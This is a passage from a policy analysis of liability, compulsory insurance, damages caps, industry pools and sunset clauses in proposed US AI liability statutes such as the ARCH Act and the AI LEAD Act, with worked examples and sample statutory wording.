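A third possibility is an independent verification organisation, a private tester with a state licence. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 that will license up to five such testers from July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own testers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that licensed testers would have a public supervisor and that Connecticut and Ohio's proposals bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they test. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea,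 sponsored CSIS's research. A developer could still look for the most lenient tester, so it would be safer for the state to assign the tester and bill the developer.

The insurance also has to last long enough to cover late claims. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, but the ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue after they discover an injury. A developer that stopped paying premiums after withdrawing a model could leave later claimants with nothing. A statute could require developers that publish weights, which nobody can withdraw, to buy cover for the Act's whole five-year liability period before release.

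### What the policy may exclude

A developer could satisfy a badly drafted mandate with a policy that covers almost nothing. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A policy with that exclusion could not satisfy an AI insurance mandate, but narrower exclusions could remove almost as much coverage. In July 2026, the company that writes much of the industry's standard wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Some existing cyber policies may also fail to cover an agent's actions because they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

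A policy can pay victims less than its stated limit. As *LawAI Research Notes I* points out, some insurers take the cost of defending a lawsuit out of the same sum that pays the victims. If legal defense uses $20 million of a $50 million policy, that leaves $30 million for the victims.

A statute could prevent these problems with a clause like this:

> A policy satisfies this section only if the insurer must pay any judgment under this Act, up to the policy limit, even if the model acted autonomously, a third party misused it or the developer broke a condition of the policy. Legal costs do not reduce the limit. The insurer may recover from the developer any sum that the policy would not otherwise have required it to pay.

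American trucking rules already work in a similar way. An insurer may have to pay an injured member of the public even if the trucking company's policy excludes the claim, and can then seek repayment from the company.

Insurers would charge more under such a clause, and some would insist on excluding acts of war. That exclusion needs a precise definition. After a 2017 cyberattack that governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion in losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before the case was to reach New Jersey's highest court.

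If a statute also imposes punitive damages for near misses, it should specify whether the compulsory policy covers them. Many states forbid or restrict insurance for punitive damages because it lets wrongdoers avoid punishment. But Weil's near-miss damages are meant to charge developers for risk as well as punish them. Insurers that don't have to pay these damages have little reason to look for signs of a catastrophe much larger than the policy limit.

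### Bonds, guarantees and self-insurance

A statute can accept forms of proof other than insurance to show that a developer could pay damages. These differ in whether they add money beyond the developer's own and whether anyone outside the company checks the model.

| Form of security | Who pays the victims | Who has a reason to check the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy from an independent insurer | The insurer | The insurer | Low limits and exclusions |
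| Captive (an insurer the developer owns) | The developer's own group | A reinsurer, if the captive buys cover from one | May add no new money |
| Surety bond | A surety company, which then claims the money back from the developer | The surety, though it may only check the developer's finances | The surety may demand collateral |
| Trust fund | The developer, from money it has set aside | Nobody new | Ties up cash |
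| Parent guarantee | The parent company | The parent | The same disaster may ruin the parent |
| Balance-sheet test | The developer | Nobody new | The assets may be gone when victims need them |

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. CSIS calls a captive a partition of the company's balance sheet because it mostly moves the developer's own money into a separate account. That money can still help victims if the developer can't withdraw it. But a captive does not bring in a more cautious decision-maker, which is half the purpose of a mandate.

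A balance-sheet test is particularly weak for AI companies because a developer's main asset may be a model that a disaster would make nearly worthless. A statute that allows such a test should count only cash, government bonds and other assets that would keep their value after a disaster.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Supporters of insurance point to older industries. Fire insurers founded the association that writes many American fire codes, and car insurers paid for the institute whose crash tests have influenced how manufacturers build cars. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurance could reward safer AI development as it once rewarded safer buildings in Philadelphia. All three run or advise AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

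Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), the best-known sceptics, draw on cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They argue that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall risk. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers did not know how often they happened or what they cost. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

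Cyber insurers struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its defences, and set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore saved little on its premium, as would an AI developer whose insurer couldn't see its safeguards. Insurers that asked for more thorough inspections risked losing business to competitors. Insurers also often lacked good evidence about which defences worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged written records that victims could use in court.

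Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more favourable account of the same history, crediting nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Both accounts could be right, because an insurer can easily ask whether a customer uses a well-known safeguard, but it's much harder to judge whether the customer has installed it properly or to discover a better one.

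This suggests that insurers reduce risk most when accidents are frequent and safeguards are easy to inspect, as with house fires and car crashes. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that self-driving cars might also qualify, because their crashes are visible and common enough to study. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon would not qualify, because insurers would have no long record of similar attacks and no agreed list of precautions.

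AIUC is trying to do better than the cyber insurers by selling cover only to companies that pass an audit against its own safety standard, with outside tests every three months. It is too early to know whether its customers have fewer accidents. Because AIUC limits its cover to $50 million, it has little reason to study disasters on the scale the ARCH Act covers.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that liability has limited value against many of the most serious AI risks, because insurers would help developers limit their legal exposure without making their systems safer. Their evidence supports this only for the share of the harm that insurers pay. If OpenAI caused $1 billion in harm and its policy paid $300 million, the company would bear the other $700 million and would still have good reason to prevent the accident. Today's small policies therefore preserve large developers' incentive to prevent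 harm. Requiring those companies to insure their full liability could weaken that incentive, which is another argument for large deductibles.

Weil and Arnold's point that insurance needs liability is compatible with the sceptics' point that insurers often can't assess the risk. An insurer that can't tell which developers are riskier would still charge each of them for the average risk. In the first example, a developer that expected to earn $7 million from its model would release it uninsured, because it would expect to lose only $5 million to lawsuits. It would hold the model back if it had to pay a $10 million premium. So a mandate can discourage releases that aren't worth their risk even when it doesn't make the remaining ones safer.

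Better data would help with both. Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory incident reports, and Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An insurance mandate could also require developers to report accidents and near misses to a shared database open to every insurer. Courts should not be able to use the reports as evidence of fault, or companies would have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

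### Vetoes and small developers

If a developer must have insurance to train a model, insurers can block the training by refusing coverage. CSIS acknowledges that there is something uncomfortable about letting companies unaccountable to voters set public safety standards. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims but generally don't tell them which risks to accept.

Weil would see some refusals by insurers as a benefit of the mandate, because a model that no insurer will cover may be too dangerous to train. In 2026, though, a refusal might be only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. If a statute required $1 billion of cover from commercial insurers, probably no frontier developer could comply, however safe its model was. A refusal is stronger evidence if insurers cover similar developers.

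An insurer can also be too lax about very large risks, because its loss stops at the policy limit. An insurer that sold a $300 million policy has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. An insurance mandate alone can't make anyone pay for harm on the scale of Weil's Noema example, in which an AI system kills a million people.

Small developers complain that the requirement would be harder for them to meet than for large companies. A rich company could meet a $1 billion requirement by setting aside assets it already owns. A start-up would have to buy as much insurance as it could and raise the rest. If it bought $300 million of insurance and put $700 million in a trust fund, an extra 5% a year in financing costs on the trust money would come to $35 million a year. Some start-ups would give up or sell themselves to a larger company, leaving even fewer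 developers at the frontier.

Exempting small companies would defeat much of the mandate's purpose, since they are the least able to pay damages. Weil's proposal to base the required sum on a model's capability is better. A start-up with a modest model would need little cover, while one whose model could disable a power grid would need as much as a large company with the same model. In a bill with no size threshold, such as H 8052, the mandate should also exempt students, volunteers and businesses such as a dental clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot.

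A drafter could deal with both complaints by treating a shortage of insurance differently from a refusal to insure one developer:

> Each year the insurance commissioner must publish the largest amount of coverage that insurers offer to frontier developers generally. A developer must buy the required coverage up to the published amount, and may meet the rest of the requirement with a trust fund, a surety bond or a parent company's guarantee. A developer that cannot buy the published amount may not train or release the model unless it places the whole required sum in a trust fund.

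Under this clause, insurers could not halt the whole industry by withdrawing from the market, because the published amount would fall to zero and developers could rely on other security. Insurers could still make it very expensive for one developer to continue with a model they thought unusually dangerous. A start-up without a rich parent company may still be unable to raise the rest of the required security. To keep start-ups in the market, a legislature could let developers pool their money or could have the government cover the largest losses.

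## Damages caps and tiered compensation

Even with compulsory insurance, a large enough disaster will cost more than the developer and its insurer can pay. A statute can leave the rest of the loss with the victims, or make other developers or the government pay for it. It can also cap what the developer owes, which makes the liability easier to insure but gives the developer less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

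### What a cap can limit

Suppose a developer's model kills 200 people in March and another 200 in September, and courts award $10 million per death. Without a cap, the developer owes $4 billion.

| Cap | Developer pays | Effect on the families |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million per victim | $800 million | Every family loses 80% of its award |
| $1 billion per incident | $2 billion | Every family loses half |
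| $1 billion per company per year | $1 billion | The March families may use up the money before September |

A cap per victim does little to limit an insurer's exposure to a catastrophe, because total liability still rises with the number of deaths. A cap per incident limits the total for one accident, but the statute has to define an incident. If the same dosing error kills patients in 300 hospitals, the developer will argue that it was one incident, while the families will argue that it was 300. But to reach the ARCH Act's threshold of 100 deaths, the same families would want all the deaths counted together.

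A cap on each company's total liability is the most predictable kind for insurers but the worst for safety. If an accident in March uses up a developer's $1 billion cap, liability gives the developer no reason to prevent another in September.

### The ARCH Act's civil penalties

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act caps civil penalties, which go to the state, but not compensation. The cap is $5 million "per violation", and it doesn't apply if the violation involves harm to critical infrastructure.

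The meaning of "a violation of §5" in section 7(a) is unclear, because section 5 only makes developers pay for catastrophes, without requiring or forbidding any conduct. A developer could argue that it violates section 5 only by refusing to pay. A court would probably reject this argument and treat the catastrophe itself as the violation, because section 7(a) uses the same word to describe when victims can sue.

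It is still unclear how many violations one catastrophe involves. If a model causes 150 deaths, the attorney general might count 150 violations and seek $750 million. The developer would answer that one death is not a catastrophe under the Act, so 150 deaths make one violation, with a maximum penalty of $5 million. The developer has the better argument, especially since courts tend to read penalties narrowly. But a $5 million penalty would add little to the $1.5 billion the developer would owe the families.

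The infrastructure exception has the opposite problem. If a court considered a six-hour water outage significant, the developer could face an unlimited penalty, and the Act doesn't tell the judge how to set it. A careful developer could face the same penalty as a reckless one. The state might also collect its penalty before the victims had recovered their losses. The drafters could solve these problems with a clause such as:

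> Each catastrophe is one violation, however many people it harms. The court may impose a penalty only on a developer that failed to take reasonable care or concealed a risk. The State may not collect a penalty until the developer has paid every victim in full.

Under this approach, fault affects the penalty but not compensation, so victims would not have to wait for the parties to argue about fault. The legislature would still have to choose the amount of the penalty, and $5 million is too small to influence a company that spends billions on training.

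### A cap above or below the developer's assets

In the earlier example, a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $30 million safeguard would halve that chance. The table shows how much the safeguard would save each of two developers in expected damages.

| Cap on compensation | Developer with $2 billion | Developer with $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $50 million |
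| $10 billion | $10 million | $50 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |

A $2 billion cap makes no difference to the smaller developer, which could never have paid more than that anyway. For the larger developer, the same cap removes the reason to buy the safeguard. In general, a safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster by Δp saves the developer

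Δp × min(H, A, C),

where H is the harm, A is what the developer can pay and C is the cap. With these figures, the $30 million safeguard is worth buying only if H, A and C are all at least $6 billion.

A low cap also changes the decision to release. In the earlier example, the release would earn $60 million before any spending on safety, and a developer that could pay the full damages held it back. With a $1 billion cap, a developer that skips the safeguard expects to pay $10 million in damages and make a $50 million profit, so it goes ahead. The public's expected loss is $100 million, $40 million more than the release earns.

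A fixed dollar cap also protects more of a developer's assets as the developer grows. A $2 billion cap has no practical effect on a start-up with $2 billion in assets, but if the start-up has $20 billion five years later, the cap protects $18 billion of it. A legislature that wants a cap should make it rise with the developer's size, or at least review it often.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends a much higher cap. He would make developers strictly and exclusively liable up to a limit well above what they could pay themselves, and require them to carry insurance. A developer with $2 billion in assets and a $10 billion policy would face the full cost of a $10 billion disaster, at least if its premium depended on its precautions. The improvement comes from the insurance rather than the cap, but insurers can see from the cap how much cover the law requires.

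Trout suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would lead developers to do less of the risky activity rather than take more care with it. Strict liability is also meant to hold back some releases, so this isn't necessarily a drawback. But a cap of that size would require far more insurance than developers can buy today.

### Spreading a loss across several payers

The Price-Anderson Act, an American nuclear law, handles a similar shortage of insurance by dividing compensation into tiers. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million, and then the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge, bringing the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If damages exceed that total, Congress decides whether to pay more.

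In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes something like the second tier for AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from its computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. He takes the idea from the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Unlike the ARCH Act's joint liability, this would apply even to developers that had nothing to do with the harmful model.

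Friedman would normally make the liable developer use up its own money before other companies contribute. He also considers starting the shared payments at a fixed sum, in case the developer is too useful to lose, for example because it is close to a breakthrough in safety. But a fixed starting point of $1 billion would have the same effect on the liable developer as a $1 billion cap. Friedman proposes treating the other companies' payments as a loan to the developer, which would restore much of its incentive to prevent harm if it survived and could repay them. A legislature should be wary of this exception, since any large developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

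### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout would instead have the government insure developers against risks that private insurers won't cover. Every developer that trained a model above a threshold would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. He measures the threshold in "effective compute", which is FLOP multiplied by an official estimate of how efficient the training methods are. If methods became three times as efficient, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 1.5 × 10²⁶. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated as training methods improve, although estimates of that improvement vary enormously.

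A government agency would estimate how much each kind of disaster would cost, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely each one was. Suppose the experts estimated a 0.5% chance that a training run would cause $24 billion in harm that private insurance wouldn't cover. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $120 million. If new safeguards halved the chance, the fee would fall to $60 million, which would give the developer a reason to pay for the safeguards.

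The experts would include people at the companies that pay the fees, who have a reason to call the risk small. Trout would address this with the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 15% of the group to put the risk above 1%, but 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer has the best chance of earning the bonus.

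Honesty is the best strategy only if respondents expect most others to be honest too. Trout would therefore make independent experts the great majority of respondents, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. The last measure would create another problem, since a developer could still exaggerate its competitors' risks to raise their fees.

Trout criticises the government's nuclear indemnity fees because they were based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more carefully. His own scheme could have the same fault. His sample survey question concerns "an AI trained on compute x", so a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same fee if they used the same effective compute. He does mention individual fees, and a statute should require them. The survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards,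 and the experts would need access to its test results. The developer should also pay from its own assets before the state does, as with an insurance deductible, so that it still gains from precautions the experts can't see.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he borrows, if four developers gave $1 million each to a project, the government would add $12 million, but it would add nothing to a single $4 million donation. This would help pay for research that benefits the whole industry. But money spent on research isn't available to victims, so taxpayers would have to pay for a disaster.

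### A $25 billion loss

Suppose a frontier developer's model causes $25 billion in harm. The developer has $1 billion of insurance and nothing else to pay with, since its main asset was the model. A statute modelled on nuclear law has created an industry pool of up to $10 billion, which three other developers fund in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The insurer pays $1 billion and the pool pays $10 billion, so the victims are still owed $14 billion.

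| Rule | Insurer | Other developers | Government | Left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act, no other developer in the chain | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $24 billion |
| Nuclear-style tiers | $1 billion | $10 billion | Up to $14 billion, if Congress agrees | Up to $14 billion |
| Friedman's plan, no limit on the pool | $1 billion | $24 billion | Nothing | Nothing, if the others can pay |
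| Trout's state insurer, no pool | $1 billion | Nothing beyond their fees | $24 billion | Nothing |
| Pool, then Trout's state insurer | $1 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | Nothing |

Without a limit on the pool, the three developers' bills would rise to $12 billion, $7.2 billion and $4.8 billion. One of them might go bankrupt, leaving the other two with even more to pay. A limit prevents this but leaves someone else to pay the $14 billion.

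Congress has promised to help if damages from a nuclear accident exceed the liability limit. *Senate Report 109-99* describes the promise as "full and prompt compensation to the public". But the law doesn't specify where the money would come from, and Congress would still have to vote for it. A state that enacted the ARCH Act could create an industry pool, but it couldn't promise federal money.

Even the pool's money may arrive slowly. Nuclear law limits each reactor's payments to about $24.7 million a year, so its owner would need more than six years to pay the full $158 million. A similar rule for AI would protect the other developers from a sudden bill of several billion dollars, but victims might need the money at once. The state could advance them the money and collect from the pool later.

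### How victims rank when the money runs out

With nuclear-style tiers and no help from Congress, the victims in this example would have $11 billion to cover $25 billion in losses. Suppose $9 billion of the losses are for deaths and injuries and $16 billion are for property. If everyone received the same proportion, each would recover 44 cents on the dollar. If deaths and injuries were paid first, those victims would recover in full, but property owners would get only 12.5 cents on the dollar. If the court paid claims in the order they arrived, people who sued early could be paid in full while others got nothing.

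Nuclear law requires a federal court to approve a plan for ranking claims before payouts pass 15% of the funds, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The court must therefore approve the plan while most of the money is still available.

The ARCH Act has no such rule, so a bankruptcy court would probably divide what was left of the developer. Victims would generally rank equally with suppliers and bondholders, and behind any lender that had taken the developer's chips as collateral. An AI statute with a pool could protect them better:

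> If claims may exceed the money available, the court shall pay claims for death and bodily injury before other claims, and shall pay claims of the same kind in equal proportion. It shall keep a reserve for injuries that appear later. An insurer that has compensated a property owner may recover from the pool only after all uninsured victims have recovered in full.

Without the last sentence, property insurers would compete with the victims for the same money, even though the insurers had charged premiums to take on the risk.

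### Would competitors watch each other?

Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that companies that share the cost of a disaster will monitor each other and share safety tools. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that uses up the whole $10 billion pool. The other three could halve that chance by hiring inspectors for $20 million a year, which would save them $50 million a year in total.

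The developer with the 50% share would save $25 million, so it would hire the inspectors even if it had to pay the whole cost. The others would save $15 million and $10 million, so each would rather let someone else pay. If the inspectors cost $30 million, no developer would hire them alone, although all three would gain by splitting the cost. Three developers could probably reach an agreement, but this would be much harder for the owners of 95 reactors, each of which has only about a 1% share of the pool.

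The inspectors would also need access to the fourth developer's models, and that developer may refuse to give its competitors access. The pool should therefore employ neutral inspectors and make access a condition of membership. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* favours a similar arrangement, in which a law steers the few major developers towards a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. The insurer would cover only catastrophic risks, and a developer couldn't meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

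Supporters often point to the nuclear industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares safety information. In one case Trout describes, a company ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends nuclear-style tiers for AI, says that serious nuclear incidents have declined sharply since then.

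This is good evidence that companies can police each other, but weaker evidence that shared liability makes them do so. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, four years before the operators founded the institute. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* instead attributes the institute's creation to the operators' realisation that they had large uninsured risks at their own plants. The accident had also damaged public trust in the whole industry. Most American electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other. A frontier developer that shares what it knows may lose customers to the company it helps.

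Collusion is a more serious danger in AI for the same reason. Developers that meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products, raise prices or impose expensive tests on a new competitor. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Such an exemption may be hard to pass. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a hearing on September 30, 2026, Senator Hawley rejected both an antitrust exemption for AI companies and "them colluding any further". A narrower exemption could cover only incident reports and safety tests, require a government observer at meetings, and forbid any discussion of prices or release dates.

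Careful companies have the best reason to object to the pool. In the $25 billion example, the developer with the 50% share owes $5 billion for a disaster it didn't cause and may have tried to prevent. Friedman wants safer companies to pay less, but the measures he suggests mainly reflect size. A developer that spent an extra $500 million on safety would pay as much into the pool as an equally large competitor that didn't. Each developer's share should also depend on independent test results and its record of incidents. Even then, a careful developer would pay part of the cost of its competitors' mistakes. Otherwise, that cost would fall on victims or taxpayers, who did even less to cause the harm and earned nothing from the industry.

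### What a cap might buy

No insurer will accept unlimited liability, and supporters of caps cite this as a reason to adopt them. But insurers already limit their losses by writing a limit into each policy, so a damages cap helps with insurance mainly if the statute requires the policy to cover everything the developer might owe.

The argument from investment is similar. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, observes that innovative technologies such as Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media have often had limited exposure to lawsuits. These examples don't show that limited liability caused the innovation, and some are closer to tiered compensation than to immunity. American launch companies, for instance, must insure against claims by bystanders before the government will consider covering claims above that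 insurance.

Investors in a company normally lose no more than they put in, so a cap set above the value of everything the developer owns gives them almost no extra protection. A lower cap protects their money by leaving victims to bear more of the loss. A cap therefore attracts investment mostly when it also weakens deterrence.

The best argument for a cap may be political. Nuclear law limited operators' liability and in return required them to carry insurance and give up most of their legal defences after a severe accident. This meant victims could be paid quickly. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, although the last lawsuits didn't end until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all.

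An AI bill could offer a similar exchange, in which developers accept strict liability and compulsory insurance in return for a cap on damages. It matters a great deal what the public gets in return for the cap. Ball's 2025 proposal would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they obtained private safety certification. Illinois's SB 3444 would shield them from liability in return for little more than published safety reports.

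### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

Critics of the nuclear cap call it a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, so compensation for the remaining damages, more than $42 billion, would depend on Congress.

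The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. Suppose an accident at one reactor could cause $90 billion in harm, about $74 billion above the limit. If the chance of that accident is one in 100,000 a year, the cap is worth about $740,000 a year. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cap is worth about $7.4 million a year. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, which is small for a power station.

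*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. But no American nuclear accident has yet cost more than the operator's own insurance could pay, so the record is little evidence of what a disaster above the limit would cost.

The same calculation gives a much larger subsidy in the AI example. For a developer that could pay the full damages, a $1 billion cap reduces expected liability by $90 million if a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. Nobody knows the actual chance for a frontier model, so a legislature that sets a low cap can't know how large a subsidy it is granting.

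If a legislature needs a cap to pass the bill, it could at least avoid protecting money that the developer could have paid to victims:

> A frontier developer owes no more than $50 billion in compensation for one catastrophe or the value of its assets the day before, whichever is greater. This limit does not apply to a developer that was reckless, let its required insurance lapse or concealed a safety risk.

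Under a clause capping damages at the developer's worth, a developer could still lose everything, whether it was worth $2 billion or $300 billion. Investors might complain that the clause gives them very little. It would be more useful to a parent company that had guaranteed the developer's debts, because the parent would know the most it could have to pay.

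## Sunset clauses, mandatory reviews and time limits

A statute's dates determine which accidents a developer must pay for. The ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act and Rhode Island's H 8052 have no mandatory review and no sunset clause, which would make the statute expire on a set date unless the legislature renewed it. They differ on when liability starts and how long victims have to sue.

### Start dates

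Rhode Island's H 8052 would take effect "upon passage", as H 5224 would have. That would leave developers no time to retest their models or buy insurance. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act suggests a delay of 90 days after enactment, in brackets so that each legislature can change it.

Neither text makes clear whether it covers models already in use. Suppose a developer released a model in 2025, a state's version of the ARCH Act takes effect in 2027, and the model kills 150 people in 2028. Courts generally presume that a new law doesn't attach new consequences to past conduct. The developer would point out that the Act calls "development, training, and release" the dangerous activity, and that it had finished all three by 2025. The families would answer that the Act makes developers liable for harm, and that the harm came later. One sentence would settle the dispute:

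> This Act applies to harm that occurs after it takes effect, whenever the developer released the model.

The sentence would also give developers a reason to repair or withdraw dangerous models still in use. If the Act covered only later releases, developers would have a reason to rush out risky models during the 90 days.

The US Senate's AI LEAD Act would cover any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if both the developer's conduct and the harm came earlier. This would help people whom AI systems have already hurt, but it can't prevent those injuries. It also invites a constitutional challenge. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay for lung disease in miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The Court accepted this as a way to spread the cost of the disease, but said it would hesitate to accept deterrence or blame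 as a justification for retroactive liability.

### How long victims have to sue

The ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury, or should have. The AI LEAD Act gives them four, but the period doesn't start until they have discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause.

The AI LEAD Act's four-year period can end later than the ARCH Act's six-year period because it doesn't start until the victim discovers, or should have discovered, the cause of the harm. Suppose a patient learns in January 2028 that her liver is damaged, and learns in March 2034 that an AI model had set the wrong dose of her medicine. Under the ARCH Act, her six years ended in January 2034. Under the AI LEAD Act, she could sue until March 2038, unless she should have found the cause sooner. Some courts treat an injury as undiscovered until the victim knows what caused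 it, so she might still be able to sue under the ARCH Act. The ARCH Act could remove this doubt by adopting the AI LEAD Act's words "the cause of the harm".

The AI LEAD Act also pauses the time limit for children until they turn 18, so someone hurt at the age of ten could sue until 22. It pauses the limit again from the filing of "a complaint against a developer or deployer" until final judgment. Under a broad reading, one family's lawsuit would pause the limit for every other victim. That would help the families in the hospital example, who could wait for the first trial to establish how many people had died. A developer would argue that the pause protects only the person who filed the complaint, for example a patient who sued the hospital first and the developer later.

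Neither act sets an outer time limit on lawsuits, such as 15 years after a model's release. This protects people whose injuries appear slowly, but an insurer can never be sure it has paid its last claim on an old model.

H 8052 has no limitation period of its own, so Rhode Island's general rules would apply. For personal injuries, these normally allow three years.

### When the law expires before the harm

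A legislature that wanted to try strict liability for a few years could add a sunset clause. It would then have to choose which date determines whether the law applies to a case. Suppose a developer releases a model in year 4, the law expires at the end of year 5, and the model causes a catastrophe in year 6. The table compares that case with two others under three wordings of the clause.

| The law applies to | Harm in year 5, lawsuit in year 6 | Release in year 4, harm in year 6 | Release and harm in year 6 |
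|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits filed before expiry | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Harm that occurs before expiry | Claim | No claim | No claim |
| Harm from models released before expiry | Claim | Claim | No claim |

A sunset clause that ends liability for earlier harms is unfair to victims who were hurt while the law was in force, and it rewards a developer for hiding the cause of an accident until the law expires. If the statute said only "this Act expires", a court would probably let those victims' claims survive, because a general federal law preserves liabilities incurred before a statute expired. Many states have similar laws, but some may mention only repeal, so a state bill should say what happens to existing liabilities when it expires.

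Under the second wording, the ARCH Act's expiry could cut short its twelve-month count of deaths. If a model causes 60 deaths in the six months before expiry and 50 in the six months after, only the first 60 count, so none of the families of the 110 victims would have a strict liability claim.

It also weakens deterrence long before the law lapses. Suppose people will use a model for five years, and each year it has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A $15 million safeguard would halve that chance, saving the public $25 million over the five years. If the developer releases the model at the start of year 4, the law covers only two of those years. The safeguard then saves the developer $10 million, so it doesn't buy it. In general, if q is the yearly chance of harm H, T is how long people will use the model and s is the time left before expiry, the developer's expected liability is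 about

q × H × min(T, s).

Under the third wording, it is q × H × T until the day the law expires, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

### Waiting for the law to lapse

The third wording has its own drawback, because a release one day after expiry carries no strict liability. In the example, releasing the model just before expiry costs the developer $40 million, made up of $15 million for the safeguard and $25 million in expected damages. If each month of delay costs it $8 million in profit, it will hold back any release due in the last five months before expiry, then release the model without the safeguard. Under the second wording, a month's delay saves less than $1 million in expected damages, so the developer wouldn't wait.

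A large developer probably loses far more than $8 million from a month's delay, since competitors keep releasing better models. It would delay only a release with an unusually large expected liability, but the law matters most for those releases.

A drafter could make waiting much more expensive by using the date when training began:

> This Act expires on December 31, 2036. It continues to apply to harm that occurs before December 31, 2046, if the developer began training the model that caused the harm, or any model from which it was derived, before this Act expired.

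To avoid this clause, a developer would have to postpone training and leave its chips idle or use them for something else. Holding back a finished model wouldn't be enough. The reference to derived models stops a developer from slightly retraining an old model in 2037 and calling it new. The ten-year limit gives insurers an end date.

### Two laws that keep expiring

Congress has put expiry dates on two laws that divide the cost of disasters. The Price-Anderson Act created the tiered coverage for nuclear accidents, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act has the federal government share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks.

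| | Price-Anderson Act (commercial reactors) | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act |
|---|---|---|
| First enacted | 1957 | 2002 |
| Extended | 1965, 1975, 1988, 2003, 2005, 2024 | 2005, 2007, 2015, 2019 |
| Lapses | August 1987 to August 1988; August 2002 to February 2003; January 2004 to August 2005 | January 1 to 12, 2015 |
| Current expiry | End of 2065 | End of 2027 |

The nuclear lapses lasted much longer but did little damage. Coverage under the Price-Anderson Act depends on when a reactor received its licence or construction permit, much like the third wording above. Existing plants so stayed in the scheme, and insurers could keep covering them. Only new projects lost protection, and during the lapses after 2002 no American company was starting a new reactor.

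Coverage under the terrorism program depends on when an attack happens, as in the second wording, so a lapse removes protection from every insured building at once. According to BOMA International (2026), a trade association of building owners, the two-week lapse of 2014–2015 caused technical loan defaults, slowed financing and put billions of dollars in mortgage securities at risk. The association was lobbying for renewal, and two weeks is a short time in which to measure such effects. But it is right that a one-year policy starting in July 2027 runs six months past the program's expiry, so insurers may warn customers that their terrorism cover will end in December. The uncertainty therefore starts up to a year before the law expires. A state insurer of last resort for AI would have the same problem if its authority ran out while developers' policies were still in force.

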